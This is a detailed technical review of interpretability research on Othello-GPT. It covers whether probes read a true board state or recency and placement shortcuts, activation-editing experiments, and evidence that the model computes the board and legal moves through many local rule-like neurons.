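Someone who suspects that a probe gets its score from how recently each square was played can combine the controls above into a five-step test.

1. **Declare the feature.** "Recency" could mean that a square was among the last four moves, or the exact number of moves since someone played there, or the time since its contents last changed. The exact number also reveals who placed the disc, because the players alternate (except after a pass). If the latest move has age 1, the player who has just moved placed every disc with an odd age. To test recency without the player, one can group the ages in pairs, such as 1–2 and 3–4.

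2. **Fit it alone.** Train a flexible predictor on the declared feature, without the activations, and test it on new games. It is best to tell the predictor which squares are occupied and have it predict only colours, so that it cannot mistake a disc for an empty square.

3. **Score the probe only where that predictor errs.** On these discs, a probe that merely reproduces the recency predictor will get almost nothing right, one that guesses colours at random will get about half, and one that reads the board will get nearly all. The discs that the predictor gets right need a separate score, because a probe that always gave the opposite answer would also do well on its mistakes.

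4. **Measure what the activations add.** Train one probe on recency alone and another on recency together with the activations, and divide the gain by the headroom. Shuffling colours among discs of the same age gives a second estimate.

5. **Compare matched games.** The earlier steps rely on averages over ordinary games, in which a disc's age, its location and its chance of having flipped all vary together. With matched games one can change the ages while keeping the board the same, or change the board while keeping the placements the same.

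A result from Li and colleagues bears on the third step. They sorted squares by how long each had held its current contents, and found that nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares in the middle of the range. They infer that the network takes a while to register a change and later begins to lose it. A probe that reads recency should do best on the newest discs, so the lower accuracy on recently changed squares counts somewhat against that shortcut. But those squares include both newly placed discs, which such a probe would get right, and newly flipped discs, which it may get wrong. One would have to score the two groups separately to know.

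### Two matched pairs

The following games illustrate the last step and do not come from a published experiment. They compare three imaginary readers. The recency reader knows who made the last two moves and where, and guesses the colour of every other disc from averages. The placement reader knows who played on each square but not when, and assumes that no disc flips. The board reader knows the true position.

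The first pair keeps the board the same and changes the ages:

- **C5, C4, E3, C6, B5.** Black's C5 turns D5 black. White's C4 turns D4 white, and Black's E3 turns it black again along with E4. White's C6 turns C5 white, and Black's B5 turns it back.
- **C5, C6, E3, C4, B5.** Black's C5 again turns D5 black. This time White's C6 turns it white. E3 turns E4 black, C4 turns C5 white, and B5 turns both C5 and D5 black.

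Both games end with black discs on B5, C5, D4, D5, E3, E4 and E5, white discs on C4 and C6, and White to move. The only difference is that White played C4 before C6 in the first game and C6 before C4 in the second. The recency reader has enough information to determine C6 but not C4 in the first game, and C4 but not C6 in the second. The placement reader gives the same answer for both games and gets D5 and E4 wrong. The board reader gets every disc right in both games.

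A different definition of recency would change this result. C4 and C6 are both among the last four moves in each game, so Garg's recency summary is identical for every square and could not produce different answers. Comparing the strength of the probe's output can also help, because a probe that is always right about C4 but less confident when the disc is older may still be affected by recency.

The second pair keeps the placements the same and changes the board:

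- **C5, C4, F3, E6.** After Black's C5, White's C4 turns D4 white because it lies between C4 and E4. Black's F3 turns E4 black, and White's E6 turns D5 white.
- **C5, E6, F3, C4.** Here White's E6 turns E5 white because it lies between E4 and E6. F3 turns E4 black as before. White's C4 turns D5 white but cannot turn D4, because E4 is now black.

| Square | True colour after C5, C4, F3, E6 | True colour after C5, E6, F3, C4 | Placement reader, both games |
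|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | White | Black | Black |
| D5 | White | White | White |
| E4 | Black | Black | White |
| E5 | Black | White | Black |

*The four centre squares. The other discs are the same in both games, and the placement reader gets them right.*

Black and White have each played on the same squares in both games, so the placement reader must give the same answers for both. It is right about D4 in only one game and about E5 in only the other. Fitting would not help any predictor that ignores the order of moves. The recency reader does no better, because nobody plays on D4 or E5 and it has no move there to use. If it guessed that a disc next to the latest one in the same row or column had the latest player's colour, and that other centre discs kept their original colour, it would be wrong about both squares in both games. Only the board reader correctly changes its answers for D4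 and E5 between the games.

The two games end with different moves, so a timed summary could distinguish them. Adding the same Black move, C3, to both removes this clue. D4 is then black in both games, while E5 is still black in the first and white in the second. Garg's placement summary for E5 is now the same in both games, so a probe that gets E5 right in both must use information that this summary lacks.

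The pair of games also reveals use of the approximate flip rule from the end of the last section. The rule labels E5 white in both games, with or without C3, because it still counts E4 as white after F3 has turned it black.

Passing the test on a few openings would prove little, because sequences this short recur many times in 20 million training games and the network could have memorised the resulting boards. A stronger experiment would need to use many pairs from the middle of the game, where most move orders are new to the model, and report how often the probe is right about both games in a pair. On a square like E5, where the two games differ, a probe that gives the same answer for both is right half the time on average but never right about both.

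## Does the model use the board that the probe reads?

The tests so far measure what a probe can find in the activations. They don't involve the model's own predictions, and a network can hold information that it never uses. In the eight-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues, a linear probe got 98.3% of squares right after the fourth layer and 99.5% after the last. But changing the network's representation of the board in either of the last two layers had no effect on the next move.

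This can happen because each layer reads the residual stream through its own weights. Information in a direction that those weights map to zero has no effect on that layer, even if a probe can easily find it, and it tends to stay in the stream because layers only add to it. After the last layer, the model scores each of the 60 playable squares with one weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the vector. At least 452 independent directions can therefore affect the scores only by rescaling the whole vector, which leaves plenty of room for a board that the model no longer uses.

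To test whether the model uses the board that the probe reads, researchers stop the model partway through its computation, edit the activations so that the probe reads a different board, and let the model finish. If the model uses what the probe reads, it should predict the moves that are legal on the new board.

### Editing with the probe's gradient

Li and colleagues did this with their nonlinear probe. For the edit, they kept the trained probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until its output matched the board they wanted:

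*x′* ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*) / ∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output and *B′* is the desired board, which differs from the original in one square. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives *B′* a low probability. *α* sets the size of the step. The derivative points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves the vector the opposite way.

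They edited only the vector at the latest move, which the model uses to predict the next move. The vectors of earlier moves still describe the original game, and attention in the next layer brings some of that information back. In one example, they changed the colour of C4 after the fifth layer, and one layer later the probe read the original colour again. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last, and the later layers eventually stopped changing C4 back. Starting at the fourth layer worked best.

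An edit is scored by comparing the legal moves on the new board with the model's top predictions, taking as many predictions as there are legal moves. Each illegal move among those predictions counts as an error, as does each legal move missing from them. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 test boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on a second set of 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

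Each illegal move on the list counts as two errors on this measure, because it displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the list was entirely right for at least 94% of the boards, and 0.06 means at least 97%. Even without any edit, only about 1.3 moves per list were wrong for the new board, because changing one disc leaves most legal moves unchanged.

### Adding a direction

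Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition after each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added the linear probe's row of weights for "mine" on that square to the residual stream:

*x′* ← *x* + *α* *p*<sub>mine</sub>

Adding the direction was as effective as the gradient edit, with an average of 0.10 errors. It is also better evidence about what the model uses, because the direction is the same in every game, whereas gradient steps can change all 512 numbers in any way that produces the desired probe output.

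They also removed discs from the board and undid flips. To undo a flip, they trained another linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, picked one of those discs, and subtracted the "flipped" direction. The model's predictions then moved most of the way towards those for a board on which that disc had not changed colour.

| Edit | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues, gradient) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
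| The same, on unreachable boards (Li and colleagues, gradient) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour (Nanda and colleagues, addition) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues, addition) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda and colleagues, gradient) | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip (Nanda and colleagues, subtraction) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

*Average number of errors in the predicted legal moves, measured against the edited board.*

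A model that relied only on the placement shortcut, a record of who played where, could not respond to the flip edit, because that record contains nothing about flips. The flip edit left more errors than the other edits did, perhaps because the model also stores the disc's new colour and the subtraction only partly changes it.

Counting errors in a ranked list is lenient. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, points out that in Nanda's first experiments the newly legal moves got much less probability than the moves that had been legal before. A list can be right even so. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, therefore compared the model's full set of probabilities with the ideal ones. They trained their own eight-layer network on random legal games and scored edits in two ways. The first score covers only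 the squares whose legality the edit changes:

Edit Index = (*d*<sub>old</sub> − *d*<sub>new</sub>) / (*d*<sub>old</sub> + *d*<sub>new</sub>)

The two distances are from the model's prediction to the ideal predictions for the old board and the new one. The index is −1 if the model still predicts for the old board and +1 if it predicts perfectly for the new one. The second score, Edit Fidelity, is the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over all squares. A version of the linear edit scored +0.82 on the index and 0.70 on Edit Fidelity, and a gradient edit scored +0.83 and 0.72. An index of +0.82 means the prediction is about ten times closer to the new board than to the old one, so the edits still work on the stricter measure, though not perfectly.

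### Boards that no game can reach

Suppose Black has opened with C5, which turns D5 black. White can reply on C4, C6 or E6. Now suppose we edit the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white. On the new board, White could still play C4 or E6, but not C6. B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. A white disc on B5, for instance, would trap the black disc on C5 between itself and D5.

No game leads to the edited board. It has five discs, three black and two white. A board with five discs comes after exactly one move, and every opening move leaves four black discs and one white.

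If the model now predicts B5, D3 and F5, it cannot have got them from the move list, which still contains only C5. The edit has not changed who played where or how recently. This is true of any successful edit, but using an unreachable board, one that no game can produce, also rules out another explanation. If a game could produce the new board, the edited vector might resemble the one the model computes for that game, and the model might respond with whatever shortcuts work there.

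Removing a disc has the same effect. Every move adds exactly one disc, so no list of moves of the same length produces a board with one fewer disc. Baldwin also made the model treat a square as occupied when nobody had played on it.

Li and colleagues divided their test boards into reachable and unreachable ones, but Brodjian and colleagues note that the code for changing a disc does not guarantee a reachable board. In their own tests, Brodjian and colleagues checked reachability with an exhaustive search over games. Of 1,000 edits to real 20-move games, 441 produced a reachable board and 555 an unreachable one, and the search ran out of time on the other four. The linear edit had an index of +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones, while the gradient edit had +0.84 and +0.82.

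These results are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model predicts moves directly from recency or placement, without using the board that the probe reads. They are much weaker evidence about how the model determines the colours on that board. A model could guess each disc's colour from rough rules in its early layers, store the guesses, and use them to work out the legal moves. Editing a stored guess would then change the predicted moves just as well as the same edit in a model that had applied the flip rule exactly.

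The guesses would have to be accurate. The edit changes only one disc, so the new predictions are right only if the model has the right colours for the discs around it, many of which have flipped since they were placed. A model that tracked placement but ignored flips would often get those colours wrong. But a model using the approximate flip rules that might raise the floor in Garg's comparison would pass this test.

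An unreachable board can still contain patterns that occur in ordinary games. In the example, whether B5 is legal depends on B5 being empty, C5 being black and D5 being white, which is a common combination. A model with a separate rule for each short line of squares would therefore also predict legal moves on unreachable boards.

### Which layers use the board

Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues edited several layers in each run, so their results don't show where in the network the board matters. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. From a given position, they ran the model on one of two possible next moves and changed the activations so that the probe read the board the other move would have produced. They then compared the model's scores for every square with its scores after actually receiving that other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked mainly in the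 middle layers and early in the game.

Brodjian and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They trained a small network to produce an activation vector from a board, the reverse of what a probe does, and then replaced the model's own vector with it.

| After layer | Probe skill | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
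| 3 | 0.93 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.95 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.97 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.97 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 0.98 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 0.98 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

*Results of Brodjian and colleagues for standard Othello. Probe skill is the share of a simple guesser's errors that a nonlinear probe avoids. A negative fidelity means that the edit made the prediction worse overall.*

The board is as readable after the eighth layer as after the fifth, but replacing it works only after the fourth and fifth layers. Overwriting the vector to replace the board also destroys everything else in it, which alone could explain the failure in later layers. However, the linear edit leaves the rest of the vector in place and also fails from the sixth layer onwards.

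The likely reason is that the model has by then begun to turn the board into a list of legal moves. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by stopping the later layers from attending to earlier moves. Doing so from the seventh layer onwards raised the model's loss by only 0.013 nats per move, from about 2.03. Starting at the sixth layer raised it by 0.076, and starting at the fifth or earlier raised it by at least 0.258. So by about the fifth layer, the vector at the latest move holds nearly everything the model needs from the game so far.

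This makes it harder to interpret the failed edits in the one-layer networks of Hazineh and colleagues. (A network with four layers and a single attention head behaved much like the full-sized one.) In a one-layer network, an edit after the first layer is also an edit after the last, and edits after the last layer fail in the large model too. The result does show that the small network doesn't compute its moves from the finished board that the probe reads, since no layer remains to use that board. The network could still use partial information about the board within its only layer.

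Researchers also disagree about the late game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on "surface statistics" then, because their edits had little effect. Nanda and colleagues also suspected a simpler mechanism, since the correct legal moves often become readable before the board does, yet their edits after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They edited many layers and report that the model's predictions change only when they edit enough of them. Information from earlier layers may survive a single edit, or later layers may undo it. If a one-layer edit fails late in the game, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the board.

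### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million random games and found that an edit in a single middle layer could be enough, with some tuning of its strength. Some edits changed more than they should have. When Baldwin changed A1 from white to black, the probe also read B2 as black, and the model gave a low probability to B4, which should have stayed legal. A1 and B2 lie on the same diagonal, and the probe's directions for them overlap. Either the model stores the colours of the two squares together, or the probe has learned to use B2 as a clue about A1.

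To avoid such side effects, Baldwin set all 64 squares at once. The linear probe turns 512 numbers into 192, three for each square, and its pseudo-inverse turns a desired set of 192 back into a vector of 512. Baldwin computed this vector for a board from one game and used it to replace the model's vector partway through another game. In one example, the model still clearly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones, though its probabilities were uneven. Across roughly 28,000 replacements, the model gave illegal moves the least probability when Baldwin replaced the vector in the fourth or fifth layer. When he replaced it in earlier layers, the board mostly reverted to the original game.

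This experiment counts against recency and placement more directly than changing one disc does. After the replacement, the vectors of all the earlier moves still encode the original game, including who played where and when. The only information about the new game is what Baldwin wrote through the board probe. A model that relied mainly on the age of each disc, or on who placed it, should have kept predicting moves for the old game.

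The same method had only a limited effect on another feature that probes could read accurately. Baldwin generated games in which each player preferred squares near one corner and played the preferred move 80% of the time, then trained a new model on them. Linear probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. Editing this feature sometimes changed the model's most probable move, but the previous top move still ranked above the other legal moves, and no setting turned a preference for the top left into one for the bottom right. Stronger edits made the model give similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves.

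The board itself explains much of the probe's 99% accuracy. A player who prefers the top left leaves discs there, so a probe can predict the preference from the position. Probes for the preferred corner still reached 93% on the original model, which had not been trained on such players' games. When Baldwin edited the preference, the board reading changed at once, and later layers then restored it. The probe's direction had mixed the player's preference with the position of the discs, which its high accuracy did not reveal.

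### Could an edit work for the wrong reason?

A successful edit might have little to do with how the model normally works. It could push the activations into a region they never reach in a real game, where the model happens to respond as expected. Or it could work through a correlated feature that the probe's direction also contains, as with A1 and B2.

Chess provides some evidence about the first possibility. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games and edited its board by adding directions from linear probes. They scaled each addition to half the length of the normalised activation vector. Much weaker edits did little, and edits ten times stronger made the model produce nonsense. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* adds that,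 to keep the output valid, the strength should fall exponentially as the game gets longer.

Activations far from the normal range do exist, but they tend to produce nonsense. An Othello edit has to make some moves legal and others illegal, on a different set of squares each time, and neither the probe nor the edit contains any information about which moves those are. A vector in an abnormal region seems unlikely to give the right answer by accident on over 90% of test boards.

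Brodjian and colleagues also checked whether their board-to-vector network had only memorised examples. They found the ten training boards closest to the target, averaged the model's activations on them, and wrote that average into the model. This had an Edit Index of −0.09 and made the overall prediction worse, so similarity to training boards is not enough for an edit to work. An accurate probe does not guarantee a successful edit either, since edits mostly fail in variants of Othello without flips, where the board is still easy to read.

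The correlated-direction objection is harder to answer. Davis and colleagues warn that probes often pick up incidental correlations, and that a probe that works well for reading a model's state may work poorly for changing it. In their chess model, edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability of legal moves, while edits based on sparse autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time. The choice of direction can therefore determine whether an edit works, so a failed edit does not prove that the model ignores the board.

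The low error counts are some evidence that a successful edit changes only the intended disc. They cover the whole list of predicted moves, so an edit that also changed several neighbouring discs would usually add errors. But they would not reveal a change to a neighbour that left the legal moves the same. A more specific test would compare edits to discs that still have their original colour with edits to discs that have flipped. If the probe's direction mainly recorded who had placed a disc, the edit should work less well on flipped discs, because their current owner is not the player who placed them.

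Another response is to edit the activations without a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that edits defined by a probe may not match the directions that matter for the model's own predictions. Their method changes the activations to make one continuation more likely and another less likely, and they found it more reliable than earlier methods in language models. It would be less useful for the question about Othello, because raising the probability of B5 directly would not show whether the model had relied on a white disc being on D5.

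### What happens after the next move

Each of these edits applies to a single prediction. When the next move arrives, the model recomputes the board from the list of moves, which the edit leaves unchanged, so the changed disc does not carry forward.

Brodjian and colleagues measured this in a simulated scene of two moving discs, in which the model predicts the next image. An edit that moved one disc had an index of +0.61 for the next image and −0.63 for the one after, which means the model had largely gone back to the disc's old path. The change lasted only when they also rewrote the earlier images to agree with it. They did not run this test in Othello.

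One of Baldwin's edits offers some evidence of how the model builds the board. Linear probes can read whose turn it is with over 99% accuracy, and Baldwin reversed this turn signal in the first layer. The board did not change immediately, but over the following layers the model rebuilt it from the other player's viewpoint. Some discs were wrong, and in one example the model gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. If the model had first worked out which discs were black and white and only then relabelled them as mine and theirs, we would expect every disc to switch correctly. The errors suggest that the model uses whose turn it is at many points in the computation, though the edit may also have left some turn-dependent information unchanged. For example, some attention heads attend only to every other move, and they may find those moves by their position in the list.

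The edits that change disc colours do not reveal how the early layers compute those colours. By the fourth or fifth layer, the model has turned the list of moves into a colour for each disc, and the edit replaces that result. The later layers respond the same way whether the original colour came from an exact flip rule or from a collection of rough rules.

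## Does the model compute the board by one general rule or by many local ones?

A program that follows Othello's rules updates the board after each move by applying the same flipping procedure to the previous board. Othello-GPT must arrive at the same board differently, because a transformer finishes computing the board for one move too late to use it in computing the next.

### Why the model cannot update a finished board

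Othello-GPT has too few layers to compute every board in a game the simplest way, by applying one round of flips to the previous board. In each layer, attention at move 20 can read only what the layers below have computed for earlier moves. Suppose the board for each move is complete after the fifth layer, which is roughly where edits to it work best. The complete board after move 19 is then available only from the sixth layer onwards. If the sixth layer applied the flips for move 20, the result would reach move 21 in the seventh layer and move 22 in the eighth, which is the last. A chain of 60 such updates would need about 60 layers.

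In the third layer, the vector at move 20 can still draw on what the first two layers computed about the board after move 19, but that result has some colours right and others wrong. So the network cannot rely on a single component that decides exactly which discs each move flips, since that component would need its own earlier results as input.

This does not force the network to guess. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems with a finite number of states in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule:

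*q*<sub>t</sub> = *δ*(*q*<sub>t−1</sub>, *σ*<sub>t</sub>)

In Othello, *q*<sub>t</sub> would be the board after move *t* together with whose turn it is, *σ*<sub>t</sub> the move, and *δ* the rules. A network can combine the moves first instead of working through the states one by one. Each move is a function that turns any board into another board. The network can merge the functions for moves 1 and 2, for moves 3 and 4, and so on, in parallel. A second round merges these pairs into blocks of four, and six rounds are enough for 64 moves. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any such system exactly with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

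The general construction needs vectors whose length grows with the number of possible states, and Othello has vastly more possible boards than the 512 numbers in the model's vector. The theorem shows that a shallow network can be exact, but not that a network of this size is wide enough to be exact for Othello.

Liu and colleagues call any exact solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. Recency and placement are shortcuts in another sense, because they only correlate with the board. An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the two kinds can overlap in a trained network. They trained shallow transformers on 19 systems, with sequences of 100 steps, and for each system the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. One system records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The network seems to have counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was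 odd. This method is exact in principle, but the network's accuracy dropped on sequences with an unusual number of 1s, apparently because it had rarely seen those counts in training.

Training the network to write down the state after each step and to favour recent steps fixed the problem, because the network could then read the last state it had written and update it. Othello-GPT has no written record of earlier board states to read.

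### How the model records which squares are empty

In 2024, researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes the board. In an interim report, they guessed that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a collection of independent local rules that are sometimes wrong. They could not rule out that it had also learned a more compact algorithm.

The easy part of computing the board is determining whether each square is empty. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from this project, describes separate mechanisms for the latest move and for earlier ones. For each of the 60 playable squares, the first layer's MLP has a neuron that is active only when a player has just played there. The neuron adds "not empty" for that square to the residual stream. The latest move's vector starts out with no information about earlier moves, so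 attention has to bring it in. One attention head in the first layer carries over the move made one turn ago, and another the move made two turns ago. Three more heads spread their attention over every second move further back, which would cover the rest of the game, but the note does not check this last step.

The list of moves directly gives the occupied squares, so this mechanism doesn't need a heuristic. In the process, it does sort the moves by how long ago they were played.

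### A rule that is sometimes wrong

Colours are harder, and here the group worked out one rule in full. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows the square C4 through the start of one game. After the sixth move, to A4, the first layer's output gives about equal probability to "mine" and "theirs" for C4. The second layer's output correctly favours "theirs". Much of this change comes from a single neuron, number 421 in the second layer, which follows this rule:

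*If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

"Theirs" here means the colour of the disc just played on A4, because the other player moves next. A4 is at the top of column 4. If the move trapped discs down that column, those discs now have that colour, and the disc at the far end of the line already had it. But A4 can also be legal when it traps discs only along the top row or a diagonal, and then no disc already in column 4 changes colour. An exact rule would depend on who owned the discs in the column before the move, whereas the neuron's rule depends only on B4 and C4 being occupied.

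The note checks the rule against 50 games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 were both "theirs" after the move to A4, as the rule assumes. In six, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine", but the neuron still fired and pushed the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. So the rule was right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games (84%) in which the neuron fired.

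Later layers repaired the damage in all seven games. The probe reading for the affected squares became correct after the second layer in one game and after the fourth or fifth in the others.

The note also explains how the neuron stays inactive when B4 is empty. A first-layer neuron blocks it whenever someone plays A4, unless B4 has already been played. If it has, three attention heads carry a signal from that earlier move, which switches the blocking neuron off. Nobody has traced the corresponding check for C4.

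The whole rule accounts for only 20–25% of the change at C4 in the note's example game. Two other neurons in the second layer contribute to that change, and they also push squares below A4 towards "theirs". This would be expected if many overlapping rules contribute to how the model represents each disc.

This is limited evidence for a claim about the whole board. The group gave two more reasons. First, the rule for A4 does not carry over to other parts of the board, as it should if the network applied one rule everywhere. Second, in many games the probe's reading of a square goes back and forth over the first five layers before it settles. That fits a sum of fallible rules, but it also fits a network that keeps revising an estimate as attention brings in better estimates from earlier moves.

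### Copying colours from earlier moves

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found evidence of this kind of copying. Most attention heads attend either to the moves of the player whose turn it is or to the opponent's. The attention they give each earlier move hardly varies from game to game and usually falls with distance. So a head weights an earlier move mostly by who made it and how long ago, whatever the move was.

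Maar suggests that these heads copy each disc's colour from the drafts at earlier moves. They copy most strongly from moves where the disc flipped, since the network also marks flips in the residual stream. Recent moves count for more, so the result is close to the disc's colour after its last flip. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and the new flips.

In one of Maar's examples, the first layer wrongly represents D3 as an opponent's disc at position 19 in the game. D3 had flipped at position 16, and the draft for that position recorded the flip. Attention in the second layer brings this record forward and corrects D3 to "mine". The MLP in the same layer then marks D3 as flipped by the latest move and changes it to "theirs". An error in the draft for position 18 does not matter, because attention averages over several earlier moves.

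Maar tested how much of the attention layers' computation this explains by reducing the activations to a few directions, mainly those for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped", and running them through the attention heads. On occupied squares, a probe read the same colour from the result as from the real attention output 81.8% of the time. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, square and stage of the game. With the "flipped" direction alone, agreement was 76.8%. Maar calls the account a rough approximation, which seems fair because random guessing would give about 50% agreement.

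The next test gave evidence against local rules. Maar had found neurons that seemed to detect specific flips, such as one for flipping D3 when the line ends at C2. Maar listed all rules of this form, each with an end disc, a direction and a number of discs to flip, and matched neurons to them. For each move, Maar kept the activations of the neurons whose rule applied and replaced those of all other neurons in a layer with their averages. If the neurons Maar kept computed the flips, the right discs should still have flipped. The flips were no more accurate than when Maar averaged every neuron, except in later layers where many neurons were left untouched.

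Maar takes this as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out readable rules, but notes that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code may have had a bug. The result doesn't refute local rules in general. The A4 neuron would not be on Maar's list, because it ignores who owns the discs and how many of them flip. If the model computes flips by summing many rough rules like that one, keeping only the neurons that match an exact rule would discard most of the neurons that contribute. But then the rules are much less tidy than the A4 example suggests, and nobody has yet shown that a full set of them is enough to compute the board.

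### The rules for legal moves

The evidence for local rules is stronger for the step from the board to the legal moves. The 2024 group looked for neurons that respond to the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is an empty square next to a line of opposing discs that ends at one of the mover's own. The group scored each neuron by F1, which combines how often a pattern is present when the neuron is active with the share of boards with a pattern that activate it. Over 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a set of patterns that all make the same move legal.

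The group counted 1,036 possible patterns. Neurons of this kind in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons for more than one move raised the coverage to 90.6%. Both figures may be too low, because the total appears to include patterns that can't occur. Counting along the lines of the board gives 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares and another 76 for the four centre squares, which are never empty. If the group divided by 1,036, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

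Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, which suggests several neurons support each move. In the last layer, switching off a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. The group thinks these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

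In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) in the sixth layer. The model still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, but it did much worse when they removed the neurons, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

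They also tested the rules one square at a time. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. The move should then lose probability when the first pattern makes it legal, but not when the second does.

| Effect on the move | First pattern | Second pattern | First pattern, outer squares | Second pattern, outer squares |
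|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its old value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its old value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

*Results of switching off the neurons for the first pattern. The outer squares are the 48 outside the central 4×4 block.*

The neurons do what their trees describe, and on the outer squares the difference is up to tenfold. But even on those squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model also predicts the move in ways their trees don't capture.

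These trees take the true board as their input, so they can show that a neuron responds to a certain arrangement of discs, but not how the model worked out that arrangement from the moves. Most of the readable rules are in the sixth and seventh layers, where the model has already computed the board. The finding that the model predicts legal moves by local rules is therefore fairly secure, but the main evidence that it computes the board by local rules is the A4 example.

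In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) found readable rules mostly in the early layers, which seems at first to contradict Singh and colleagues' result. Zhang trained a six-layer network on 6×6 Othello and approximated each MLP by a larger network in which few features are active at once. Decision trees described 58.1% of the first-layer features almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% of the last-layer features. The likely explanation is that Zhang's trees could also use the history of the game, while Singh and colleagues gave their trees no history beyond the latest move. One of Zhang's first-layer features, for example, is active until someone plays on either of two particular squares. At an F1 threshold of 0.90, trees described 71% of Zhang's last-layer features, though many of these trees are too deep for a person to understand.

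### Recency as an ingredient

All of this work found signs that the model represents recent moves. The first layer has a neuron for each square that a player has just taken, and separate attention heads for the moves one and two turns back. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes for "just played" squares and combined them with board and flip probes to work out what each neuron reads. The attention heads Maar studied give more weight to recent moves. The 2024 group also found "clock neurons", which track how many moves have been played, regardless of which moves they were. These could help the model predict legal moves, since edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game, but how the model uses them is unclear.

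Zhang tested the effect of recency features at a point in a game where the latest move was to square 32 (squares are numbered from 0 to 35). Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one for "the latest move is 32" and one for "the latest move is 18". The combined probability of the two moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In this one case, the model's predictions depended on which square the features marked as newest.

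None of this counts against world-state tracking. Every flip starts from the newest disc, so even a program that follows the rulebook needs to know which disc is newest. Othello-GPT uses recency to compute the board, and its later layers use the board. If the model instead computed legal moves directly from the age of each disc, recency would be an alternative to tracking the board, but the successful edits to the board are strong evidence against that.

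The same is true of the A4 rule. It is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, since it is usually right but ignores relevant facts. But its output is evidence about the colour of three discs. The model adds this to the output of other rules about the same discs and predicts its moves from the total. Singh and colleagues found that these outputs seem to be combined in a single record. They removed the directions that a linear probe uses to read the board after the sixth layer and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as chance level, so a linear probe could find no second copy of the board there.

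### Is a board built from local rules a genuine one?

The number of rules arguably doesn't matter. An 8×8 board has 960 patterns that make a move legal, and the same patterns determine which discs flip. A network with an exact detector for each pattern would never make a mistake, although it would contain nothing like the general procedure. On this view, the board is genuine if it is accurate whatever the order of moves and the model relies on it. The depth constraint also supports this view, because this network could not carry out the step-by-step method that people think of as the real thing.

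This also affects how to read Garg's comparison, because a floor with enough rules about flips to match the probe would itself compute the board.

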